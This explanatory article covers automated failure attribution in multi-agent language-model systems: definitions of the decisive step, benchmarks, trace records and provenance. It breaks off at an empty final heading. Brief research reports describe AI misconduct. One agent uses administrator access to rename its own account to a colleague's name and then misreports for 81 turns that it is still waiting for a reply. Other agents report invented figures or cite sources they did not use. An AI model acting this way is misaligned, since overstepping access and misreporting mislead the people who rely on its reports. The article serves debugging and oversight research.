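# Automated failure attribution in systems of interacting AI agents

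## What failure attribution asks, and of which systems

Automated failure attribution is the task of using a program to find which agent and which action caused a system of language-model agents to fail. The usual input is the record of one failed run, and the usual output is an agent's name and a step number. Without this information, a developer who sees a five-agent system give a wrong answer does not know which agent's instructions to change, or whether the problem lay in a tool that all five share.

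### Agents and the ways of joining them

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program built around such a model so that the model's output can trigger actions. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for systems of agents, divides an agent into four parts. The inputs include the user's instructions, the developer's constraints and any stored state. The model maps these to a decision, and an action interface turns the decision into a web search, a database query or executed code. The outputs include an updated state. The result of each action informs the next decision. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), this loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps, and it often exceeds 40 when an agent is resolving an issue in a software project.

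Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances that have separate conversation contexts and are coordinated through code. A model's context is the text it has in front of it when it produces its next action. Separating contexts keeps that text short. For example, one agent can read a customer's whole order history and pass on a summary a twentieth as long. But Anthropic estimates that these systems usually process 3 to 10 times as much text as a single agent, and compares the loss of detail at each handoff to a game of telephone. The separation also complicates attribution, because an agent can act sensibly on everything in its own context and still act wrongly in light of what another agent had already found.

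Three arrangements cover most of the systems that later sections discuss:

- An orchestrator delegates. A lead agent plans the work, hands out subtasks and combines the results. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system that recurs throughout this literature, has an orchestrator directing a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent.
- Agents hold a group conversation. They take turns adding messages to a shared thread, often under role names such as "data analyst". The CaptainAgent algorithm assembles a new team of this sort for each task.
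- A fixed workflow sets the order in advance. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, as on an assembly line. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners preferred such static workflows, because they limit how much the agents can decide for themselves.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes designs without direct delegation, in which agents subscribe to events on a message bus or read and write a shared store with no coordinator. Each design can fail in its own way. An orchestrator can leave out of its summary a detail that a subagent needed. If a router drops an event, the system handles nothing but doesn't crash.

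### Runs, steps and traces

A run is one execution of an agent system on one task, from start to outcome. A step is one action by one agent in that run, such as a message or a tool call, and the trace is the record of the run. In the invented and much shortened trace below, the task was to count the days in March 2024 on which a certain ferry carried more than 500 passengers.

| Step | Agent | Action | Result on record |
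|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Requests the daily passenger counts for March 2024 | Task sent to web agent |
| 2 | Web agent | Downloads a file from the ferry operator's site; reports that the March counts are ready | passengers_2023_03.csv, 31 rows |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Requests a count of the days above 500 | Task sent to coding agent |
| 4 | Coding agent | Runs a short script on the file | 11 |
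| 5 | Checking agent | Confirms one row for every day of March; approves | Approved |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Gives the final answer, 11 days | Run ends normally |

The right answer was 14. Most readers would attribute the failure to step 2, where the web agent fetched the file for the wrong year. One could also argue for step 5, because the checking agent could have seen the year in the file name.

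Dependable computing, the engineering study of systems that must keep working, uses the terms fault, error and failure for the stages of such a mishap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, here the download. An error is a deviation in the system's state, here a file of 2023 figures that every later step treats as 2024 figures. A failure is a violation of what the task required, which in this run occurs only with the last line.

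Even the numbering of steps depends on a convention. *CoLFA* (2026), an attribution method, counts a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool, as the table does. If a system logged the file and the script's result as separate steps, the same run would have eight steps, and the wrong answer would be step eight instead of step six.

### Why ordinary debugging falls short

Agent systems often lack two things that programmers usually have when an ordinary program crashes: an error message with a line number, and the ability to reproduce the crash by running the program again on the same input.

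Most failures in these systems produce no error message. Ma and colleagues ran 12 example systems and found that about 75% of failures were plausible-looking answers that turned out to be wrong or unusable, while exceptions made up about 6% and timeouts 2%. Those runs used small, cheap models, and they found that different models fail in different ways, so the exact shares may not hold for other systems. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found a smaller gap in bug reports, with 108 reports of silent errors and 71 of crashes. Bug reports probably undercount silent errors, because someone has to notice that an answer is wrong before reporting it.

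Running the system again may not reproduce the failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but in practice some remains, which *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) attributes to the hardware on which providers spread the computation. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the same baseline agent, with the same prompts and temperature zero, solved 88 of 100 tasks in one pass and 91 in another. Fifteen tasks changed outcome, six from success to failure and nine the other way. Two passes are too few to estimate a general rate, as the paper notes, but they show how a developer could change a prompt, see a failed task succeed and credit the change with what was luck. Tools that return different results on different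 days, and automatic retries that alter the route through the system, add further variation.

An error can also become visible long after the fault that caused it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, and labelled the root cause in 619 failures. In 602 of them, the error became explicit before the recording ended, a median of 17 steps after the root cause. In 60% of those 602, the first evidence appeared only at the final step. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Those figures depend on one language model's annotation of the traces, though the first study also found long delays.

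Wang and colleagues describe a run with a long delay between the error and the failure. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended with nothing done. Someone who read only the last fifty entries would see the agent waiting but not why. But the evidence is often in the trace. In 72% of the 95 runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the failure.

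### Four neighbouring questions

Attribution assumes that the run is already known to have failed. Detecting the failure is a separate task, and *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which covers the operation of agent systems, separates anomaly detection from root cause analysis. With an answer key, the ferry failure can be detected by comparing 11 with 14. Without one, detection can be hard, and the trace can be misleading. Ma and colleagues describe runs in which one agent found the correct answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A language model grading such a run afterwards may pass it because the correct answer appears in the record.

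Classification identifies the kind of failure that occurred. The best-known scheme, MAST, sorts multi-agent failures into 14 modes. Someone could correctly file the ferry run under faulty verification without identifying the step that caused the failure. A developer who knows that step 2 caused it may still be unable to name the type of mistake.

Repair comes after attribution, and the fix need not be made where the failure is attributed. A developer could fix the ferry failure by changing the web agent's instructions, making the checking agent compare dates, or adding one line of ordinary code that rejects files from the wrong year. Attribution narrows the search for a fix. In *CARE* (2026), a procedure for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, the diagnosis determines whether a case leads to retraining the model or fixing part of the system around it. A wrong diagnosis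 does lasting damage, because training on a failure that a broken tool caused teaches the model to work around the tool.

Papers in this field routinely use "responsible agent" to mean only the agent whose action caused the failure, but the term is easily confused with moral or legal responsibility. A web-browsing program is not liable for damages, though the company that built it, or the one that deployed it without a date check, may be. That depends on duties, contracts and foreseeable harm, none of which a trace records. An attribution could serve as evidence in a dispute over liability but could not decide it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that existing studies may conflate where a failure appears, what triggered it and which party should bear responsibility.

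### How the task got its name

Developers attributed failures long before anyone proposed automating the work. They tested a system, read the logs of failed runs, decided what to change and tested again. Early tools for agents checked runs against specifications. According to *HPFA* (2026), these tools could detect known failure patterns but not determine which component had caused a run to fail, or at which step.

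*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the term "automated failure attribution" and set it out as a research problem of its own. The paper came with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which three experts labelled the decisive step, meaning the step held to have caused the failure. The labelling took about 84 hours of expert time, which was itself a reason to automate the task. Two measures from the paper have become standard. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method names the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled agent. Agent accuracy is easier to score well on. In the ferry run, for example, if step 1 were the labelled step, a method that blamed step 6 would still name the right agent, because the same agent took both steps.

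The literature then grew quickly. The survey by Qi and colleagues lists 29 methods and eight datasets, though some of the methods adapt older work on decision-making among several agents, and others warn of trouble during a run instead of explaining it afterwards. The survey sorts the methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference approaches. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) instead sorts methods into four families. It classifies DoVer, which edits a failed run and executes it again, as "intervention-based", while the survey classifies it as "constraint-guided". The scope of the task has also widened. Zhang and colleagues wrote about multi-agent systems, whereas *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task for "one or more interacting agents".

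Researchers still do not agree on what failure attribution is. Qi and colleagues list its definition first among the open problems, because different papers use the word "attribution" to mean naming an agent and a step, naming a type of error, or finding a defect in the workflow that connects the agents. Scores from these papers are hard to compare even when they carry the same label.

### Cause as against correlation

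These disagreements involve the word "cause", which most of the field understands in terms of intervention. Saying that step 2 caused the ferry failure means that if the web agent had fetched the 2024 file, with everything before that step unchanged, the run would have ended in the right answer. A correlation is a weaker claim. Suppose that over a thousand runs the system fails more often when the web agent downloads several files. The downloads might be causing failures, or hard questions might both require more downloads and be answered wrongly more often. In the second case, limiting each run to one file would change nothing or make matters worse. Observing more runs of the same mixed kind will not separate the two explanations, but changing the number of downloads while holding the question fixed can. *CARE* applies this reasoning to changes in a live system. If failures begin after an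 edit to an agent's instructions, the timing alone does not show that the edit caused them, so where feasible the procedure replays the case and varies the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If this does not isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues likewise define the decisive step by what would happen if someone corrected it. This definition does not require anyone to make the correction, and many attribution methods only read the trace and estimate what the correction would have done. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position in its title that the counterfactual must actually be run.

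## What it means for a step to have caused the failure

The most common definition of the decisive step is the one Zhang and colleagues introduced with Who&When. There are several others, and the choice of definition can change which step in a run counts as decisive. Much of the disagreement is over whether to blame the agent that set the run on a wrong course or the agent that missed the last chance to correct it.

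### A five-step run

Suppose five agents have to work out how many museum visits per resident a town had in 2022. The planner states the year in 80% of runs, and the searcher then always finds the right figure. When the planner leaves the year out, the searcher picks the right year half the time. The analyst and the writer make no mistakes. The checker catches a wrong year only 2% of the time, but when it does, the team corrects the answer. One run goes as follows.

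| Step | Agent | Action | Chance of success after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | 90.2% |
| 1 | Planner | Requests the visitor figure without naming a year | 51% |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports the figure for 2021 | 2% |
| 3 | Analyst | Divides it correctly by the population | 2% |
| 4 | Checker | Approves | 0% |
| 5 | Writer | Formats the answer | 0% |

The last column shows the prefix value, V(t), a term from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). V(t) is the probability that the system succeeds if the first t steps are kept and it generates the rest again. After step 1, half of the continuations find the right year and the checker rescues 2% of the other half, so V(1) is 51%.

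### Rival definitions

Zhang and colleagues start from the mistakes in a run. They replace the mistaken action at step t with a "correct" one, leave the earlier steps unchanged, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If the modified run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest wins. With d for the decisive step:

d = min { t : step t is a mistake, and correcting it turns failure into success }

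The planner, the searcher and the checker all made mistakes in the museum run, and correcting any one of them gives the right answer, so d = 1. *AgenTracer* (2025), which trains a model to do attribution, adopts this definition. *CORRECT* (2025) uses the same formula but first describes decisive errors as ones that make success "impossible", which the formula does not require. The planner's omission satisfies the formula, yet the team still had a 51% chance of success after it.

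Impossibility is the criterion in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper behind the TraceElephant benchmark:

d = min { t : every feasible continuation of the first t steps fails }

The checker's last chance to catch the error was at step 4. Only formatting remained after that, so d = 4. Chen and colleagues justify this result by the agents' roles: if a verifier misses an upstream mistake it was supposed to catch, the failure belongs to the verifier's step. The formula and this justification can give different answers. If the checker never saw the source and so couldn't have noticed the wrong year, the formula would give step 2, but someone reasoning from the agents' roles might still blame the checker.

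Read literally, the formula makes hardly any failure inevitable before the last step, because a language model that samples its words gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including one in which the writer puts down the right number. Shen and colleagues therefore use a threshold. They define the point of no return as the earliest step from which V stays at or below 15%, with a margin for sampling error. In the museum run that is step 2, but a threshold of 1% would give step 4.

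Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, needs no correct action at all. The tool lets the agent choose again at step k, using the same model and instructions, and runs everything after it afresh. As the original run failed, the effect of redrawing step k is simply V(k − 1), the chance that the new run succeeds. The largest effect is a poor guide to the cause. Redrawing step 1 also redraws the searcher's choice, so even a harmless opening remark would seem to matter. Shah instead takes the latest step that still has a measurable effect and calls it the point of commitment:

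d = max { k : the confidence interval for the effect of redrawing step k excludes zero }

Redrawing step 2 rescues 51% of runs, which 20 attempts will show clearly. Redrawing step 3 or step 4 rescues only 2%. Twenty attempts at step 4 have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of producing no rescues, and one or two rescues would still leave zero inside the bootstrap interval that Shah uses. The decisive step therefore comes out as 2 with 20 attempts, but would come out as 4 with 1,000 attempts, which would produce about 20 rescues.

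If "feasible" means "has some chance of happening", this rule and the one from Chen and colleagues pick the same step when given unlimited samples, because the latest step whose redrawing could save the run is also the earliest step after which nothing could save it. In this example, the answers 2 and 4 differ only because the number of samples is limited.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do not look for a unique step. A language model proposes K replacements for each step, with K = 3 in their experiments, and the step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any of them rescues the run:

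CRS(t) = max over k = 1, …, K of [1 if replacement k leads to success, otherwise 0]

Steps 1, 2 and 4 can all score 1, and so can step 3 if one of the proposals has the analyst question the year. Taking the maximum makes the score sensitive to K when the continuation is random. A step whose replacement rescues one run in ten would have a 27% chance of scoring 1 at K = 3 and a 96% chance at K = 30. CausalFlow executed the modified runs on only one of the paper's four benchmarks and used a model to predict the outcome on the other three. It then averages the score with the verdicts of two model critics and confirms a step if the average reaches 0.5. A successful rescue contributes only a third to that average, so it cannot confirm a step by itself.

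In *SearchAuditor*, a study of agents that search the web, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the mechanism of the failure. Correcting it must make a right answer attainable "under competent subsequent search", which is a weaker requirement than that the corrected run succeed. They reject the inevitability criterion, instructing the judging model that a step can be decisive even if the agent could have recovered later, because the critical step is "not the last chance to fix it". In the museum run this definition points to step 1, though one could argue that nothing was settled until the searcher chose 2021. They allow for such doubts by recording a span of acceptable steps, here steps 1 to 2.

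The curve V can also be used to divide the blame among steps. Shen and colleagues define the drop at step t as V(t − 1) − V(t) and the step's share of the blame as that drop divided by V(0). In a failed run the drops add up to V(0), so the shares add up to one. The planner's step gets 43%, the searcher's 54%, the analyst's 0% and the checker's 2%. They call the step with the largest drop the "decisive step", which is step 2 here, and the first step with a statistically significant drop the "onset", which would be step 1 given enough samples.

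These differences also show up in real runs. Shen and colleagues estimated V along 47 failed runs of coding agents and asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each. Of the 162 steps the models marked, 7 coincided with the largest drop, 67 came before it and 88 after. A human annotator marked 23 steps in a subset of the runs, 2 of which coincided with the largest drop. The location of the largest drop is an estimate, and a rough one in most runs. Even so, a method trained to find first mistakes would be of little use to a program that has to decide when to abandon a run and start again. Such a program has to detect when V falls below the value of a fresh start. With unlimited time, that is already the case after the planner's step, where V is 51% and the value of restarting is 90.2%.

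### Whether the first mistake always wins

The clause about later actions in the Who&When definition makes a run's first mistake the decisive one whenever the task is achievable. If that mistake is corrected and every later action is also correct, the run contains no mistakes and succeeds. The first mistake therefore always passes the counterfactual test, and because the definition selects the earliest mistake that passes, the test never changes which mistake is selected.

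This holds even for a mistake that the agents repaired. If the planner had misspelled the town's name and then corrected it, the misspelling would still be the decisive step, even though the run failed because of the year. Zhang and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since they say that some mistakes in a failed run do not lead to the failure. *CoLFA* explicitly tells its judge to ignore errors that the agents later corrected.

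A narrower reading avoids the problem by assuming that the later agents respond to the correction as they normally would and still make any mistakes they would have made anyway. *ReCast* (2026) defines its target this way, placing a feasible corrective action at step t and re-executing the run from there. But the outcome of re-execution can vary. Suppose the searcher found the right year only 60% of the time even when the planner had named it. Correcting the planner's step would then rescue the run in about six executions out of ten, making step 1 decisive in those and step 2 decisive in the rest. A label based on one execution would therefore depend partly on luck, while a definition based on many executions needs a threshold for how often a correction must succeed.

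The Who&When guideline asked annotators to choose the responsible agent first and then one of that agent's steps, rather than apply either reading. If several agents had made mistakes, annotators were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and if no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to name one. An annotator who considers a wrong figure more serious than a vague request would choose step 2, although the paper's formula gives step 1. The benchmark's labels therefore record expert judgements of severity and may not satisfy the published definition.

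### When two errors are each enough

If the museum run had no checker and the analyst made an independent mistake, dividing by the population of the wrong town, correcting only the year or only the population would leave the answer wrong, provided that the later agents kept their own mistakes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) allows for this by defining the decisive step only when at least one single correction would rescue the run. If later actions are idealised, an achievable task always has such a correction, but the result is misleading because the planner takes the whole blame, and the task would fail again if a developer fixed only the planner.

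Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a problem for the simplest test of causation, the but-for test, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the standard example of several arsonists who each drop a match when one would be enough. No arsonist is a but-for cause of the fire, yet it would be odd to say that none of them caused it.

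The related problem of preemption arises when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Similarly, suppose a web agent finds nothing but reports an invented figure. If it had reported finding nothing, the orchestrator would have used an outdated cache. Correcting the web agent would therefore not have prevented a wrong answer, even though the user received the figure it invented.

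*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Joseph Halpern's modified definition of actual cause, which handles both patterns. Under this definition, a candidate is a cause if changing it changes the outcome, and other facts, called witnesses, can be held at their actual values during the test. The candidate must also be minimal, with no part that would suffice alone. The invented figure counts as a cause of the wrong answer when we hold fixed the fact that the orchestrator never consulted the cache. For the errors about year and population, no witness makes either one a cause alone, because holding the other at its actual value leaves that error in place. Only changing both changes the outcome, so the cause is the pair. This is a sensible description of the run, but a benchmark that allows only one step number cannot record it.

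Inevitability and the point of commitment still identify a single step in such cases, but which step depends on how the errors combine. If either error is enough to cause failure, they identify the first and miss the second. If the run fails only when both occur, they identify the second, because the run could still have succeeded after the first. Shah therefore adds a second measure, the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. For every possible ordering of the steps, it fixes them one by one at their original actions while resampling the rest, and measures how much fixing each step raises the probability of failure. A step's Shapley value is the average of these increases over all orderings.

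Shah tested it on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong, each of which goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Keeping the first bad step unchanged raises the probability of failure from 9% to 30%, and keeping the second as well raises it to 100%. Each step's average increase over the two possible orders is 0.455, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. If either error alone were enough to cause failure, the same calculation would give each step 0.245, because the probability of failure would already be 51% with both steps redrawn. The steps share the blame equally in both cases, which seems right, but this means giving up the idea of one decisive step.

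A benchmark can also leave out runs with several independent errors of comparable weight, as Liang and colleagues told their annotators to do. Scores on their benchmark therefore measure how well methods do on failures with one main cause, though real failures may have several.

### When the agent merely stops

An agent can fail by not doing something it should have done. For example, a customer-service agent might look up a booking, tell the customer that a colleague will take over, and end the conversation without making the requested change. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this an omission and contrast it with a harmful action, which makes the goal unreachable. To find harmful actions, they look for the earliest change to the database from which the correct sequence of operations can no longer produce the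 required end state. An omission has no such step, so they label the point where the agent gave up, and acknowledge that this is a convention. Most failures in their customer-service runs are omissions.

The final step qualifies under the inevitability formula because no continuations remain after it, but the same would be true in any run that ended too early, whatever the reason. A judge looking for the origin of the failure may reasonably choose an earlier step, such as the one where the agent misread the booking and concluded that it could not help. In one set of airline tasks, Naagarajan and Streif found that a judge named the labelled step 41% of the time. Telling it that the give-up point counted as decisive raised this to 85%, so most of its apparent errors had come from a disagreement about the definition.

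Omissions inside a longer run raise a different problem, because an action that nobody took has no step number. If the orchestrator was supposed to call a checker and never did, every later step at which it could have done so is a candidate. In 284 of the 1,243 failed searches that Liang and colleagues studied, the agent never looked for or inspected the decisive evidence. Their annotators still had to pick an existing step. Under the guideline, they were to choose a query only if it set the harmful direction, not merely because it was unhelpful.

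### What counts as the correct action

Any definition that involves correcting a step requires knowing what the agent should have done instead. *Who Broke the System?* assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at each step. In practice a person or a model has to supply it, and competent people disagree about what it is. In the museum run, one engineer may call step 1 a mistake because a planner must pass on the year, while another may not, because the searcher could read the original question and should have taken the year from there. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which one analyst expects the agents to begin with a web search and another accepts beginning with code. It replaces the single decisive step with a set of pairs, each containing a step and the reasoning that makes it a failure from one point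 of view.

The replacement must also be an action the agent could have known to take. With hindsight, the writer at step 5 could replace the wrong number with the right one, and the run would succeed. If that counted as a correction, the last step would be correctable in every run that ends in a wrong answer. *CoLFA* avoids this by judging each action on the information available at that step. *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the time. It then compares how directly each candidate explains the failure, rather than following the usual preference for the earliest step. In one Who&When run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16, which matches the benchmark's label.

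Redrawing a step instead of correcting it avoids having to define the ideal action, because the alternative comes from the agent's usual behavior. But redrawing misses errors that the agent makes every time. Suppose the planner's instructions never mention years, so it leaves the year out in every run. Redrawing its step produces another request without a year. V(0) and V(1) are then both 51%, so the drop at step 1 and the planner's share of the blame are both zero. Yet adding one line to its instructions would prevent the failure, and a method that corrects the step would identify the omission.

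## What must be recorded before a failure can be attributed

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing what each agent did, and most also require knowing what information the agent had at the time. Agent systems differ widely in how much of this they record.

### Three levels of record

The least detailed type of record in common use contains only what the agents wrote. For the ferry run, it would include the web agent's report that the March counts were ready. If the file name appeared only in the tool's result, a reader could not tell from this record that the figures were for 2023. The reader could still see errors within the messages, such as a wrong sum.

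A full trace adds each agent's actual input, the raw results of its tools and the version of any file or database it worked on. The inputs can show which of two agents made a mistake. If the web agent's input contained "March 2024", the wrong download was its own error, but if the software that passes messages had shortened the request to "March", the problem began earlier. A record of outputs alone could look identical in both cases.

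The record should show which version of a file each step read, because two steps can read the same file before and after a third step changes it. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this history for coding agents from the files their runs leave behind. It separates steps that only inspect the code from steps that change it, and arranges both in a tree that shows which state each step acted on. Models using the tree found faulty steps with an F1 score of 46–48%, against 16–19% for the same models reading the run files directly. (F1 combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of named steps that are faulty.) Some of that gain may come from the search procedure used with the tree.

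The third level is a record complete enough to restart the run from a chosen step. It needs the system's code and settings, plus a snapshot of the files, databases and conversations at that step. Only this level lets a developer change the step and see whether the outcome changes. If the snapshot leaves out the state of a random-number generator, the restarted run may not repeat the original.

### What TraceElephant measured

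Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much the fuller records help. They ran CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on research and web-browsing questions, and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, on real software issues. For SWE-Agent, they treated functions such as planning and tool use as the components that could be at fault. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. Three experts labelled the failures.

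A small program placed between each system and its language model copied every request and reply, so the agents' code needed no changes. Each trace contains the exact input to each model call, the output, and any available tool logs. It also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code as metadata.

They then removed parts of the traces and asked a judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o, to find the labelled agent and step. They gave the judge the correct answer to the task (or, for code, the test results) and let it open individual steps as needed.

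| Record given to the judge | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 76.5%" in their abstract. This is the relative gain in step accuracy, which rose from 17% to 30%. The relative gain in agent accuracy was 22%. When the judge received the whole trace in one prompt instead of browsing it, step accuracy rose from 16% to 28%, so the benefit does not depend on browsing. But even with the full trace, the judge named the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten.

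The outputs-only condition resembles the older Who&When benchmark, which records what agents wrote but not the full context they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from those logs. If so, some of the benchmark's labels are based on guesses about the missing inputs.

Early mistakes are hard to spot even in a full record. On Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of the traces to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and step accuracy ranged from 9.6% to 24.3%. But they shortened each request to 3,000 characters, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

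TraceElephant also provides an environment for rerunning each system. In the replay method that Chen and colleagues tested, a model first proposes up to three candidate steps and describes what a correct output would look like at each. The method reruns the system up to a candidate step, alters the agent's input there to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many runs failed even after a correction, which they attributed to flaws in the systems' design. The check can therefore show that an agent behaved better over those steps, but not that the correction would have made the run succeed.

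### Provenance

The provenance of a piece of information is its source and the agents and tools that handled it on the way. In the ferry run, the number 11 came from a script, which took its data from a file on the operator's website. Without a record of that chain, a judge would have to guess which earlier message had supplied the wrong number.

Zhu and Pu measured how much attribution depends on such links. In their artificial workflows, a system has to update one record, such as a customer order. One of nine kinds of component picks a valid reference to the wrong order. Nothing looks wrong until several steps later, when another component looks up the reference and a tool successfully updates that order. A final check then reports the mismatch. With complete traces, the five models named the step that introduced the bad reference in 34% to 97% of 216 faulty runs.

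When the researchers hid which reference each component had chosen, this fell to zero for every model. Some of that drop is built into the test. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began, and hiding the choice makes the two records identical. A method that always gives the same answer to the same record could therefore be right at most half the time. Hiding the table that linked references to orders, along with other provenance data, lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. But four of the five models were at least as accurate when tool inputs and state changes were hidden. Extra detail about a fault's consequences can distract from its origin.

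Some provenance records are more trustworthy than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links that the software records as it runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that an agent declares itself. The software can record that an agent received a document, but a person or model has to infer whether the document changed the agent's decision, and testing that inference may require a replay. An agent's citations and stated reasoning are only declarations, since a model can cite a passage it did not use. The order of entries in a log is even weaker evidence of a link, because a step can follow another without depending on it.

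Information also changes as agents pass it on. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that claims passed as plain text through five stages changed in meaning and picked up unsupported details. Sending each claim with its source, evidence and history reduced both problems. This record would let a developer see which agent added a detail, though the claim itself could still be false.

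### When the record is silent

A missing log entry is evidence that an event did not happen only if the system would have logged that event. Suppose the ferry trace has no entry in which the checking agent opens the file. The agent may have skipped the check, or the logging code may record web requests but not local file access. Only the first explanation would justify blaming the agent for not looking. Numbering the entries can reveal that some were lost, but not that the system never logged a certain kind of event.

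Benchmark builders can discard runs with incomplete traces, but a developer may have to diagnose them. Li and colleagues, for example, discarded 402 of 6,511 runs because their traces were incomplete or cut off.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models abstain when a record is insufficient. They took pairs of runs with different true origins, hid fields until the two records were identical, and told the models to abstain if the evidence did not point to a single origin. On the more detailed of these records, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max 100%. No model named one on the sparsest records. Telling the models to rule out other origins first lowered the rate for Claude Opus 5 and the two GPT models, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. It also led GPT-5.6 Sol to abstain on 34% of the cases that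 did have an answer, up from 24%.

### What standard tools record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, often across many machines. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's timing and status and links it to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify the fields for calls to agents. These conventions are still in development. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

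The standard fields cover the kind of operation, the model provider, any error and, where available, the agent's name and version. The conventions also recommend recording settings such as temperature. But the messages an agent received and produced, its instructions and its tool definitions are opt-in, and logging software may truncate the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make search queries and retrieved documents opt-in too, and a document's entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. With these options off, the ferry trace would show which agents ran, how long they took and that none reported an error, but not that they were counting the wrong year.

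Zhu and Pu tested models on a record limited to fields with generic equivalents in OpenTelemetry. The models detected failures almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, but named the correct origin at most 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers pointed to the visible symptom. Zhu and Pu read the standard cautiously, and a team that turned on the optional content would have more information. But the fields for agent calls still do not include the version of a file or database, or which earlier message a decision relied on. TinyFish adds in a commentary that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

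Tracing becomes harder when different organisations run the agents. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent should record the call and the called agent should record its own steps. If an airline's agent calls a hotel chain's agent, the airline's trace will contain the request and the reply, and the hotel's trace will contain the steps between them. To join the two traces, the companies need a shared trace identifier, and the hotel has to share its trace, which may contain its prompts and its customers' data. Without the hotel's trace, the airline may be able to attribute a failure to the hotel's agent but not to a specific step. Even with it, the airline would have to trust that the hotel had not altered the records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no reported protection against later alteration in the monitoring systems it reviewed.

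### Finding runtime faults in telemetry

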